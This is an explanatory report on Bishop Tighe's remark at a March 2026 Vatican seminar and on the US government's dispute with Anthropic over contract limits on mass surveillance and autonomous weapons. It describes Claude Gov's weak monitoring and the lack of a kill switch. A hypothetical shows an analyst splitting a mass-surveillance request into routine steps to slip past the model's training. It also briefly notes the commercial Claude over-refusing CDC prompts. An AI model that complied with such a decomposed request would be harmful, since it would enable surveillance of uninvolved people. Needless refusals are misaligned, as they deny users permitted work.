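# The Vatican's March 2026 AI Seminar and US Government Pressure on Anthropic

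## The seminar and what Bishop Tighe said

On 2 March 2026, two offices of the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, held a half-day seminar in Rome called "Potential and Challenges of Artificial Intelligence". One of the three speakers, Bishop Paul Tighe, used the American AI company Anthropic to illustrate the pressures that shape the technology. The company had set out to make AI more ethical but was now reportedly under government pressure to relax its commitments on military and surveillance uses. Three days earlier, President Donald Trump had directed US government agencies to stop working with Anthropic, according to The Good Newsroom's *Catholic Moral Theologians, Ethicists Back Anthropic in Government AI Showdown*.

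Tighe's remark was brief, but it raises the large question of whether a company that sells AI to a state can keep limits on how the state uses it once the state wants those limits removed.

### The organisers and the speakers

The Holy See, which most people call "the Vatican", runs the Church's central administration and conducts its diplomacy. Its main departments, the dicasteries, correspond roughly to government ministries. The seminar's organisers dealt more with internal administration. The Secretariat for the Economy supervises the Holy See's finances. The Vatican's profile page, *Secretariat for the Economy*, lists the office's tasks, which include budgets, procurement, an annual risk assessment, human resources and choosing suitable information technology for the administration.

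The other organiser was the Labour Office of the Apostolic See ("Apostolic See" is another name for the Holy See), known as ULSA from its Italian initials. ULSA, which John Paul II established in 1988, handles labour relations for people who work in the Vatican's departments and in the government of Vatican City. Under a statute that Pope Leo XIV approved in November 2025, an employee with a grievance must attempt conciliation with ULSA's director before taking it further, as Catholic World Report explained in *Pope Leo XIV strengthens legal protections for employees of the Vatican*.

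The seminar was in large part a workplace event. Vatican City State's *Seminar of the Labor Office of the Apostolic See (ULSA)* (2026), published on the city state government's website, reports that the Vatican's own telecommunications and information systems staff attended, along with colleagues from other services, in a full hall on Via della Conciliazione. Pasquale Passalacqua, ULSA's director, opened the seminar, and Alessandro Gisotti of the Dicastery for Communication moderated. There were three talks and a question session, and the event was over by 1.20 p.m.

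Tighe spoke first. He comes from Navan in Ireland, and since 2022 he has been secretary of the culture section of the Dicastery for Culture and Education, a senior post under the cardinal who heads the department. Catholic Review, the magazine of the Archdiocese of Baltimore, credits him with assembling a North American research group on AI, which published *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. He was still a bishop in March 2026, and Leo XIV gave him the personal title of archbishop that November, InfoVaticana reported in *León XIV hace arzobispo al vallisoletano García Macías* (2026).

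A group of employees left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2020 because they believed it was putting profits ahead of safety, and they founded Anthropic, according to Taboada Castillo (2026) in *Is AI Claude christian?*. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, answers questions, writes prose and computer code, and carries out tasks on instructions in ordinary language. The company says it wants Claude to be "good" and "wise" as well as competent, as Mares reports in *Can AI be a tool for virtue?*, and it has written a document it calls a constitution on how Claude should behave. Anthropic thanks Tighe by name in that document's acknowledgements, so he already had a connection to the company when he described its troubles.

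### The remark

Edoardo Giribaldi covered the seminar for Vatican News, the Holy See's news service, in *Vatican hosts seminar on AI and ethics* (2026). Giribaldi wrote that Tighe had referred to recent developments and to the case of Anthropic, which was "reportedly" under "government pressure to relax its ethical commitments regarding military and surveillance uses".

Giribaldi put the words from "government" to "uses" in quotation marks but left "reportedly" outside them, so the caution may be Tighe's or the reporter's. It belongs with the remark either way, because Tighe was passing on what he had heard or read. In the quoted words, he did not name the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense), say which commitments were at stake, or describe what form the pressure took. He mentioned both surveillance and military use, and the dispute concerned both.

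In the quoted words, Bishop Tighe sounds sympathetic to Anthropic but does not say it was right. He describes it as a company founded to promote more ethical AI, and his verb, "relax", makes the change to an ethical commitment sound like a step down. Readers have to infer from the setting that he disapproved of the pressure, and that inference is fair only because of the argument surrounding the example.

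### The argument around it

Tighe began with the spread of ChatGPT in 2022 and summed up its consequences with the acronym VUCA, a management term for volatility, uncertainty, complexity and ambiguity. Volatility usually means that conditions change quickly, uncertainty that nobody can forecast them well, complexity that many causes affect one another, and ambiguity that the same facts can be read in more than one way. The term describes a situation without assigning blame. Giribaldi's report uses the Anthropic case to illustrate it. The example is reasonable, since a company that wanted to be the careful developer had run into trouble with its own government over its caution.

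*Seminar on the need for AI governance in the Vatican* (Giribaldi and Rogacin, 2026), a longer version of the Vatican News coverage, reports that Tighe listed dangers he considered real even without apocalyptic rhetoric: "biological weapons, propaganda, disinformation, systems escaping human control". He contrasted what he called the technocratic paradigm, a phrase in Catholic teaching for the habit of treating technical power as its own justification, with representativeness, transparency and intelligibility.

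Tighe then argued that the development of AI does not happen in neutral spaces and is bound up with "geopolitical rivalries, commercial pressures, and personal ambitions". The Anthropic example illustrates this claim.

On the geopolitical side, he said that in the absence of international regulation, "great powers strive for technological advantage, especially in the military sphere". Neither Vatican News version explains how this leads to pressure on a company, but the link is easy to infer. A government that believes its rivals will use AI for war and intelligence without restraint would see any restriction in a domestic supplier's contracts as a handicap, and would have a reason to press for its removal. If an enforceable treaty held every great power to the same limits, a supplier that insisted on those limits would not put its own country at a disadvantage.

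That reasoning explains the pressure but does not show that the pressure is wrong. Someone who takes the rivalry seriously could accept every step and still conclude that a democratic government should want as few restrictions as possible on its own forces. The reports contain no reply from Tighe to that objection.

On the commercial side, Tighe said that "awareness of a possible financial bubble" pushes people to take risks at the expense of security. ("Security" probably means safety here. The English text reads like a translation, and Polish, in which Rogacin may well have been writing, has one word for both.) In a bubble, investment rests on profits that may never arrive. Executives who suspect one have a motive to win customers and ship products before the money runs out, and careful testing takes time. Tighe described the bubble as a general cause of recklessness and, as far as the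 two reporters record, did not connect it to Anthropic in particular. It is still relevant to the case, because a government can be a large customer as well as a regulator, and a company short of revenue will find it harder to refuse a large customer.

The reports mention personal ambition without elaborating. It isn't an odd item to include, since an Anthropic co-founder gave much the same list at the Vatican twelve weeks later. *Address by Christopher Olah* (Olah, 2026) names commercial and geopolitical pressure together with "pride and ambition".

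In the longer version, the rest of the talk concerned ordinary users. Tighe said that the companies that build AI models often also control social media, and that they design the models to adapt to users, to the point of flattery. He linked this to "hallucinations", which he described as answers that match a user's expectations but may not be accurate. Researchers usually treat flattery and hallucination as separate faults, since a model can invent a fact even when the user has no preferred answer. Tighe worried more about people who let a machine think for them without knowing enough to judge its output or ask it the right questions. He thought the damage extended beyond work and study to personal relationships and spiritual life.

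Tighe then proposed remedies for four problems. He called for cooperation and global governance of new technologies to counter competition between powers, and a culture of encounter and dialogue to counter polarisation. For inequality, he proposed a "realistic social pact" with room for different cultures and worldviews. He wanted a stronger Catholic vision of education and a stronger network of Catholic universities to address the delegation of thinking to machines. In his view, the Church could contribute through its "moral authority" and its ability to bring competent people together.

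Only the call for global governance bears on the Anthropic case, and it does so indirectly. An international agreement on military AI would take years to negotiate and would need the consent of the rival powers Tighe had just described. He did not propose, in either version, what a company should do in the meantime when a government tells it to drop a restriction, or what limits a government should observe when it buys AI. For the present he offered an attitude, citing the "wisdom of the heart" described in *Antiqua et nova*, the note on AI that the dicasteries for the Doctrine of the Faith and for Culture and Education (2025) had issued a year earlier. That wisdom means considering the whole and its parts together and asking what powerful tools are for.

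### How the accounts differ

The city state's account omits Tighe's mention of Anthropic. It is longer than Giribaldi's English report and covers the three talks in turn, but it does not mention a company under pressure, great powers or a financial bubble. In this account, Tighe is mainly concerned with personal responsibility. He says that people should neither fear nor idolise AI, that it is not neutral, and that people have to "steer" it and judge for themselves whether its answers are true.

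He also warned, according to Vatican City State, against sharing every kind of data with these systems, especially inside organisations, and used the term "shadow AI". This usually means AI tools that employees use at work without their employer's approval, which can put confidential material on an outside company's servers. He told his listeners to beware of "cognitive off-loading", or handing mental work to a machine. He ended by citing the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that the future is open, and by attacking determinism, the doctrine that everything is fixed in advance, and historicism, the doctrine that history obeys predictable laws.

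The accounts are consistent. In both, Tighe denies that AI is neutral and worries about people who stop thinking for themselves. They seem to differ because they were written for different readers. A city administration writing up a staff seminar had good reason to record the advice on office data, while a news service would naturally pick out the topical example. Still, a long summary of the talk left Anthropic out, which is some evidence that the example was not central to it.

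The longer Vatican News text, which appeared on the Polish-American site Poland.us under the date 1 May 2026, very probably describes the March seminar, though Giribaldi and Rogacin give neither a date nor a title for the event. The details fit that seminar, with Gisotti moderating, Benanti talking about power and the ranking of news by algorithms, and Tighe going from ChatGPT and VUCA to Anthropic and *Antiqua et nova*. Giribaldi and Rogacin also don't mention the lawsuit that Anthropic filed against the Pentagon on 9 March, which reporters covering a meeting in late April would be unlikely to leave out. But they omit the third speaker, Corrado Giustozzi, and call Tighe an archbishop more than six months too early.

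In this version, Anthropic faced "pressure" to soften its commitments. The word "government" is absent, but the context of great powers leaves little doubt about who was applying the pressure. The example now follows the remarks on military rivalry and the bubble, whereas in the English report it illustrates VUCA and comes before the point about neutral spaces. The order in this version makes better sense of the example, as a case of how rivalry between states affects a company. But Giribaldi worked on both texts, so they should not count as two independent accounts of what Tighe said.

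### The other two speakers

Paolo Benanti made the point about neutrality in more theoretical terms. He is a Franciscan friar who teaches at the Pontifical Gregorian University and at Luiss University in Rome, and he sits on a United Nations advisory body on AI. He argued that any technological artefact that affects a society works as "a configuration of power and a form of order". For example, he said, a news article's visibility depends less and less on its quality and more on the position an algorithm assigns to it. Whoever controls the ranking has power over what people read without having to forbid anything. He added that commercial agreements increasingly influence these arrangements.

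Vatican City State reports that Benanti also compared owning a modern car or phone with owning a horse. A horse's owner, he said, could plough with it, hire it out or use it in any other way. A modern car's buyer owns the metal, but the manufacturer decides what the software does and can add or remove functions at will. Buyers have even less control over their phones. Benanti asked how much freedom of choice people would have left once producers steered the AI in those phones according to commercial interest.

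Nobody reports that Benanti applied this argument to Anthropic. But someone who shares his unease about makers who govern the use of what they have sold might feel some sympathy for the Pentagon, since it is the buyer and Anthropic wants a say over what it does with the product. Benanti, however, was defending individuals against companies that seek profit. A defence ministry has far more power than a person with a phone, and a restriction on surveillance protects people who are not party to the sale. Still, by his reasoning the affair can also be described as a struggle between Anthropic and the Pentagon over who configures a powerful tool, and not only as "pressure on an ethical company".

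Giustozzi, who teaches cybersecurity at Rome's Campus Bio-Medico University, approached the subject from an engineering perspective. He said that human decisions underlie everything an AI system does, from the construction of its algorithms to the design of its reasoning, even when nobody can explain how its processes work. He added that people who build a system may put prejudices into it, deliberately or not, and that incomplete or distorted training data will lead to wrong or discriminatory results. He dismissed the apocalyptic stories told in films, saying that people chose AI and that it does not determine itself.

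This supports Tighe more directly than Benanti's talk does. If human choices determine how a system behaves, it matters who can pressure the people making them, and a government that wants a restriction removed is trying to change one of those choices. Tighe's use of Popper also fits, because if the future is open, military rivalry may make it likely that companies will yield but cannot make it certain.

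### The standing of the remark

Passalacqua told the audience that Pope Leo had heard about the seminar from ULSA's president, Monsignor Marco Sprizzi, and had "appreciated and encouraged" it, in the hope of "deeper awareness" in a complex field. The Pope was encouraging the event itself, before anyone had spoken, so this does not show that he agreed with an example one speaker gave.

Tighe's sentence about Anthropic was an illustration in a talk and did not go through the formal approval that *Antiqua et nova* received. Pope Francis approved that document at an audience on 14 January 2025 and ordered its publication, and the heads of two dicasteries signed it with two of their secretaries, including Tighe. The seminar's organisers had no authority to turn his sentence into a formal objection to American policy, which would have been a matter for the Secretariat of State. That department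 has exclusive competence over matters that concern relations with states, and the Secretariat for the Economy has to act with it on them.

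## Anthropic's limits on military and surveillance use

The "ethical commitments" Bishop Tighe mentioned were, in practice, two contract clauses. Anthropic's usage policy sets out what customers may not do with Claude, and the version that covered the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. The Pentagon wanted both clauses removed so that it could use Claude for any lawful purpose.

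The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail how the limits worked. A judge issued it on 27 August in a lawsuit that Anthropic brought and largely won. The judge began with facts that neither side disputed. Many rest on declarations by Anthropic's own staff, but the government offered nothing to rebut their statements about who controls the model.

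### Before the dispute

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic had to adapt its terms for them. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying sabotage campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons. In November 2024 it partnered with the data analytics company Palantir and with Amazon Web Services to provide Claude to defence and intelligence agencies, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

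The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, the version for national security users, since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* says the models better understand intelligence documents and languages important to national security. The company also says they "refuse less" when handling classified material, which a commercial model may decline to process.

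The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025, Claude received the highest cloud security certification for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. In July, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In August, Anthropic agreed with the government's purchasing agency to offer Claude Gov to all three branches.

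The two limits were in the Pentagon's terms throughout. The California court found that the Pentagon did not at the time see the restrictions on Claude Gov as a sign of any security risk. *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), which Anthropic filed in a separate case in Washington, adds that, to the company's knowledge, the Pentagon raised no objection. Officials may still have disliked the terms, since a customer may accept a restriction while trying out a product and object once it depends on the product. But the armed forces adopted Claude quickly, so it is hard to argue that the limits made it useless to them.

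### Three layers, and what remains of them in Claude Gov

Models like Claude can give answers their makers did not intend, and the danger grows when a model acts on its own with little supervision. The court describes three layers of protection in the commercial version. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, which the field calls alignment. It also runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Finally, customers agree under the usage policy to avoid "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready".

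Training and live safeguards can get in the way of legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, and the court saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. Still, a defence official could reasonably ask what would happen if a model refused an order during an operation.

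Anthropic has much less control over Claude Gov. It still trained the model, and says it tested it for safety as rigorously as its other models. The only live safeguard left is a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block an answer or change how the model behaves. A less restrictive version of the usage policy applies.

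Once a model is running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it. The company has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it operationally. Anthropic neither carries out nor supervises those tests. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company told the appeals court in Washington it has no "kill switch".

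So the two limits were purely contractual. The Pentagon's remaining technical worry was what Anthropic might put into a model before handing it over. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote of "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. The concern has some basis, because nobody can fully determine a large model's behaviour by inspecting it. But it applies to every supplier of such models, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model.

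### What would happen to a forbidden request

Suppose a defence agency has bought location records for most of the phones in an American city. An analyst there asks Claude Gov to match them with residents' web browsing and personal contacts, and to write a profile of each person who attended a political meeting. This is mass surveillance of Americans, and it breaks the limit even if the agency bought every record lawfully.

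Claude might decline, because its training still shapes its answers. It might also comply, because lawful foreign intelligence work involves much the same matching of records, and the analyst could split the job into routine steps without mentioning a meeting or a city. The monitor might give the prompts a high risk score, but that would not block the answer, and Anthropic would never see the score.

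The remaining safeguard is the contract. The analyst might know its terms and stop, or a supervisor or agency lawyer might step in. Otherwise, Anthropic could learn of a breach only from someone else, such as a contractor, a whistleblower or a journalist. Anthropic does sometimes hear how Claude is used. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive once questioned its use in a military operation, in a remark to a company that supplied the Pentagon with software. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to prevent the use, and the company later told the Pentagon that it had no objection. If Anthropic did learn of a breach, it could complain, use any remedies in the contract, or refuse to supply the next model, but the model already installed would keep working.

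If the analyst asked instead for a profile of a foreign intelligence officer abroad, the limit would not apply. It probably would not cover a file on a single American suspected of spying either, since the clause concerns mass surveillance, though people could disagree about how many targets make surveillance "mass."

A contractual limit can restrict the Pentagon even if Anthropic cannot enforce it, because government departments generally mean to keep their contracts. Michael said in a declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them "in real time" for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. If that is right, a commander under attack might have to wait for the company's permission. Anthropic denies that it ever sought an approval role, and the California court found no evidence that it had asked for any control over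 operational decisions beyond the usage policy itself. After the Pentagon blacklisted the company, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the two limits relate to "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". That distinction is sound for almost all military work, but it fails when a commander wants to do something the contract forbids, which is the situation that worried Michael.

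### How little was left to argue about

Anthropic did work with the military, though Tighe's remark could suggest that it refused to. By January 2026, the Pentagon's version of the policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations (attacks on an adversary's computers). The first government exceptions had covered only foreign intelligence analysis. Amodei also lists operational planning, modelling and simulation among the uses that the company supported.

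In talks that began in autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove every remaining restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop all of them except the two limits. The court did not name the others in its account of the talks.

Both limits are narrower than short descriptions of them suggest. The surveillance limit protects only Americans. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained that the weapons limit concerns weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely". He called partly autonomous weapons, such as those in use in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. On that reading, Claude could help plan a strike or sort through possible targets as long as a person made the decision to attack. This leaves open how much thought the person must give the decision, and someone who approves a machine's choices every few seconds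 may be exercising little judgment.

Amodei wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, neither limit had hindered the military's use of Claude. This supports his case that the limits burden the military little, but it also raises the question of why the two sides fought over them. Axios reported that the Pentagon dismissed the limits as red herrings. Neither side pointed to a mission that the limits had stopped, so the dispute was mostly about future uses and who should decide on them.

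### Why Anthropic kept the weapons limit

Anthropic's main argument about weapons is technical. Amodei wrote that frontier AI systems, the most advanced models, are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". If such a weapon mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle, no one is there to catch the error before it kills the passengers. In its brief, Anthropic mentions the deaths of American service members as well as civilians.

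He also argued that, without proper oversight, nobody can rely on autonomous weapons to exercise the critical judgement that professional troops use every day. He accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable but that the Pentagon had not taken up the offer. His statement objects to the technology as it stood in February 2026 and does not argue that a machine should never decide to kill, so his objection ought to weaken as the models improve.

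The Pentagon can reply that it tests every model before using it and knows more about weapons than Anthropic does. Amodei conceded the second point. In an email to Michael on 15 January, he said that the company was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise and that its proposals came from knowing how its own models behave and fail. This distinction seems fair, because testing can show how often a model fails under conditions the testers thought of, but war produces others, and a supplier that has seen its models fail in many settings has something to contribute. That doesn't mean the supplier should have the last word, since a manufacturer can warn a customer that a product is unfit for some use without forbidding that use.

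### Why Anthropic kept the surveillance limit

Reliability is also part of the surveillance argument. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", but it was more concerned about surveillance that works exactly as the user intends.

As an example, Amodei wrote that under current law the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little on its own. In the past, turning millions of them into an account of someone's life took more analysts than any agency could spare, which protected people even where the law did not. A capable model can do most of that work, and can do it for everyone at once. In Amodei's view, to the extent that such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with AI.

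The company based its objections on its values as well as on technical risk. It said in the California case that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", and Amodei called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. A better model would not answer that objection and would make the surveillance more effective.

### Whether the law already covers both

Michael complained that Anthropic's terms would constrain the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law". The complaint has a serious democratic argument behind it. Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and voters can remove the politicians who direct them, but nobody elected Anthropic. If every supplier added its own prohibitions, what the military could do would depend on which companies had won its contracts.

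On surveillance, the two sides hardly disagree about what the law permits. Amodei accepts that the government may buy the records, and Michael's complaint depends on the limits forbidding some things that the law allows. Existing law therefore does not substitute for the limit. The wording of a limit can also change what it covers. Gizmodo's *Anthropic wants to be the one good AI company in Trump's America* noted that OpenAI, a rival, restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may still allow legal monitoring.

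The disagreement is over who should close the gap. Amodei mentions bipartisan opposition in Congress to the purchase of such data. That could mean a law is on its way, or that legislators know about the practice and have so far let it continue. In either case, a clause in one company's contract is a poor substitute for a statute, because it binds only that company's customers and lasts only as long as the contract.

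The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials. But the directive does not ban these weapons or require a human decision on each attack, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking anyone outside the government. Anthropic's limit was stricter, and because it was in a contract, the Pentagon could not change it alone. Anthropic valued the contractual limit for that reason, which was also why the Pentagon objected to it.

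Even if the Pentagon had no plans for either use, it had good reasons to dislike the clauses. Officials would have had to settle with a supplier what counted as "mass" or "autonomous", possibly in the middle of a war, and signing could have set a precedent for other suppliers. These reasons do not show that the law already provided the protection that the clauses gave.

### The commitment that Anthropic did relax

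While defending the two limits, Anthropic loosened another safety commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, covers catastrophic AI risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had measures to keep the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its protections fell behind.

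Version 3.0 came out on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, explain that the company kept all its existing protections. It turned some of its stricter promises for the future, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. In return, it promised regular risk reports and a public list of non-binding safety goals. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also point out that the old promise had an escape clause in a footnote, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to one that the company would not have followed.

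Anthropic cites competition as its reason. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The date has made people suspicious because Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, also gave Amodei a deadline for accepting its terms on 24 February. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* places the change "in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign", but bases this on the timing. In Duffy and Eadicicco's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, an unnamed source told CNN that the change was "separate and unrelated". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, attributed it to Anthropic's confidence in its product rather than to military pressure, in an interview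 included in SouthGATV's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* attributes the change to the profit motive and sees the same weakening at other leading AI companies.

None of these sources offers evidence that the Pentagon's demand caused the change. The deadline itself almost certainly did not, because a policy that long takes more than an afternoon to rewrite, but the talks had already been going on for months. Washington did have an indirect influence. Duffy and Eadicicco report that Anthropic described its old policy as out of step with the anti-regulatory mood there, and a company has less reason to restrict itself if it doesn't expect its competitors to face the same rules. The commercial pressure that Tighe spoke of in Rome explains the change better than government pressure does. The change did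 not affect the two limits, because the Responsible Scaling Policy does not govern whether a customer may use Claude for surveillance or in weapons.

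## The government's demand and the means it used to enforce it

The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's two limits until autumn 2025, when the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to AI models. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon then told the company to drop every restriction and sign a clause letting the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". The law would have replaced Anthropic's prohibitions as the only limit on use, and in most cases the Pentagon's own lawyers would have decided what the law permitted.

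### From private talks to an ultimatum

From 4 December 2025, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, exchanged emails and draft contract language. The judge later called these private talks "staid and respectful". Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong choice.

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth made the demand a general rule by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The order came in a memorandum on AI strategy, which included the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Michael now had little room for compromise, since an exception for Anthropic would have gone against the secretary's written instruction.

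The disagreement was also becoming public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI inside democracies, and on 12 February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. News reports based on unnamed sources described both sides' positions. One quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Amodei and Michael both mentioned the "noise".

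Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, attended and gave an account of the meeting that the government did not dispute. She said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but told Amodei that none of the Pentagon's many other vendors had raised such concerns and that none would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

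Amodei refused the request on 26 February. He wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to it but would prefer to keep serving the Pentagon with the two limits in place, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain 'risk'*.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on his site Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but he gave agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during those six months. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred the military's contractors from doing business with the company and called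 the decision final.

Michael's memorandum on the risk followed, dated 2 March. Two other offices based a recommendation on it, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. Anthropic received his letter the next day. On 5 March the Pentagon announced that the designation was "effective immediately", according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The same day, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Pentagon components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days.

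Officials assessed the risk after the President and the secretary had announced their decision. The California court found that the Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March. An assessment written afterwards could still be correct, but it is weak evidence that the risk prompted the decision.

### What each measure did

Ending the contract was the mildest option, but Hegseth went further. That step alone would have lost Anthropic an agreement worth at most $200 million, and only the Pentagon's own users of Claude would have had to change anything. Amodei and the judge who later ruled for Anthropic both accepted that the Pentagon could choose its AI suppliers.

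A supply chain risk designation goes further because it also affects other companies' contracts. Section 3252 arose because some in Congress worried in 2010 that a globalised electronics industry had exposed military systems to attack. It covers the danger of an adversary trying to sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or subvert it in some other way. The secretary can exclude a designated supplier's products from intelligence, command and weapons systems, even when another contractor wants to include them.

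Under Section 3252, a company that sells the Pentagon a Claude-based tool for sorting drone footage would have to rebuild the tool on another model or lose the work, but it could still use Claude to write advertisements. Before excluding anyone, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. Hegseth's letter to Anthropic included that finding, but the Pentagon's records do not show which less intrusive measures he had considered.

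The Pentagon also designated Anthropic under Section 4713, and that designation has proved more durable. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld it in September, and it covers the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

Carrying out the Defense Production Act threat would have kept Anthropic as a supplier and taken away its right to refuse, whereas every other measure would have pushed it out. This would have affected only Anthropic and might have cost it little money, since the Pentagon would presumably have kept paying, but the company would have had to supply Claude for uses it considered wrong or unsafe. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, although it was the only one that could have given the Pentagon what it had asked for. The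 Act is best known for putting government orders ahead of other customers' orders, so using it to strike terms out of a contract would have invited a separate legal fight.

Trump's order reached the civilian government. The General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform that same Friday. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude, and State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". By the following week, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Department of Homeland Security had cut off access or were doing so, and the agency that looks after the nuclear stockpile had issued stop-work orders. One of Anthropic's partners, which had been paying it millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

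Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic was potentially the most damaging measure. He wrote in a post that no "contractor, supplier, or partner that does business with the United States military" could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would stop a company that makes boots for the Army from using Claude in its payroll office. Amazon, one of the companies that had been supplying Claude to defence agencies, would have had to choose between Anthropic and the military. Section 3252 gives no such power, and the formal letter of 3 March did not claim it. Government lawyers later described the designation as excluding Anthropic only from procurements for national security systems. In the meantime, contractors had Hegseth's post, which prohibited far more than the letter did.

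More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic, which described them as fearful and confused, and defence contractors began looking for ways to stop relying on Claude. Trade associations told the court that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude's help. For example, if a programmer had used Claude to write part of a logistics system two years earlier, it was unclear whether that part had to be removed.

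Anthropic estimated for a lawsuit that the measures together would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. The judge gave this little weight because she had suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March, so the growth came after the worst of the threat had passed. Her reasoning is fair, but the Section 4713 designation stayed in force, and customers all knew what the President had called the company. The growth does suggest that Anthropic could survive the stigma alone.

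### Two threats that contradict each other

In his statement of 26 February, Amodei objected that two of Hegseth's threats contradicted each other. A supply chain risk designation would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security, while use of the Defense Production Act would treat Claude as essential to it. Senators Edward Markey and Chris Van Hollen made the same objection in a letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They quoted a commentator at the Center for American Progress, a think tank, who had written that both claims could not be true.

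The two positions are compatible in one sense. A product may be valuable while its supplier is unreliable, and the more an army depends on the product, the more harm an unreliable supplier can do. Hegseth also presented the two measures as alternatives, so he did not have to hold both positions at once. A government that feared Anthropic might withdraw Claude in wartime could sensibly consider either compelling the company to keep supplying it or replacing Claude as quickly as possible.

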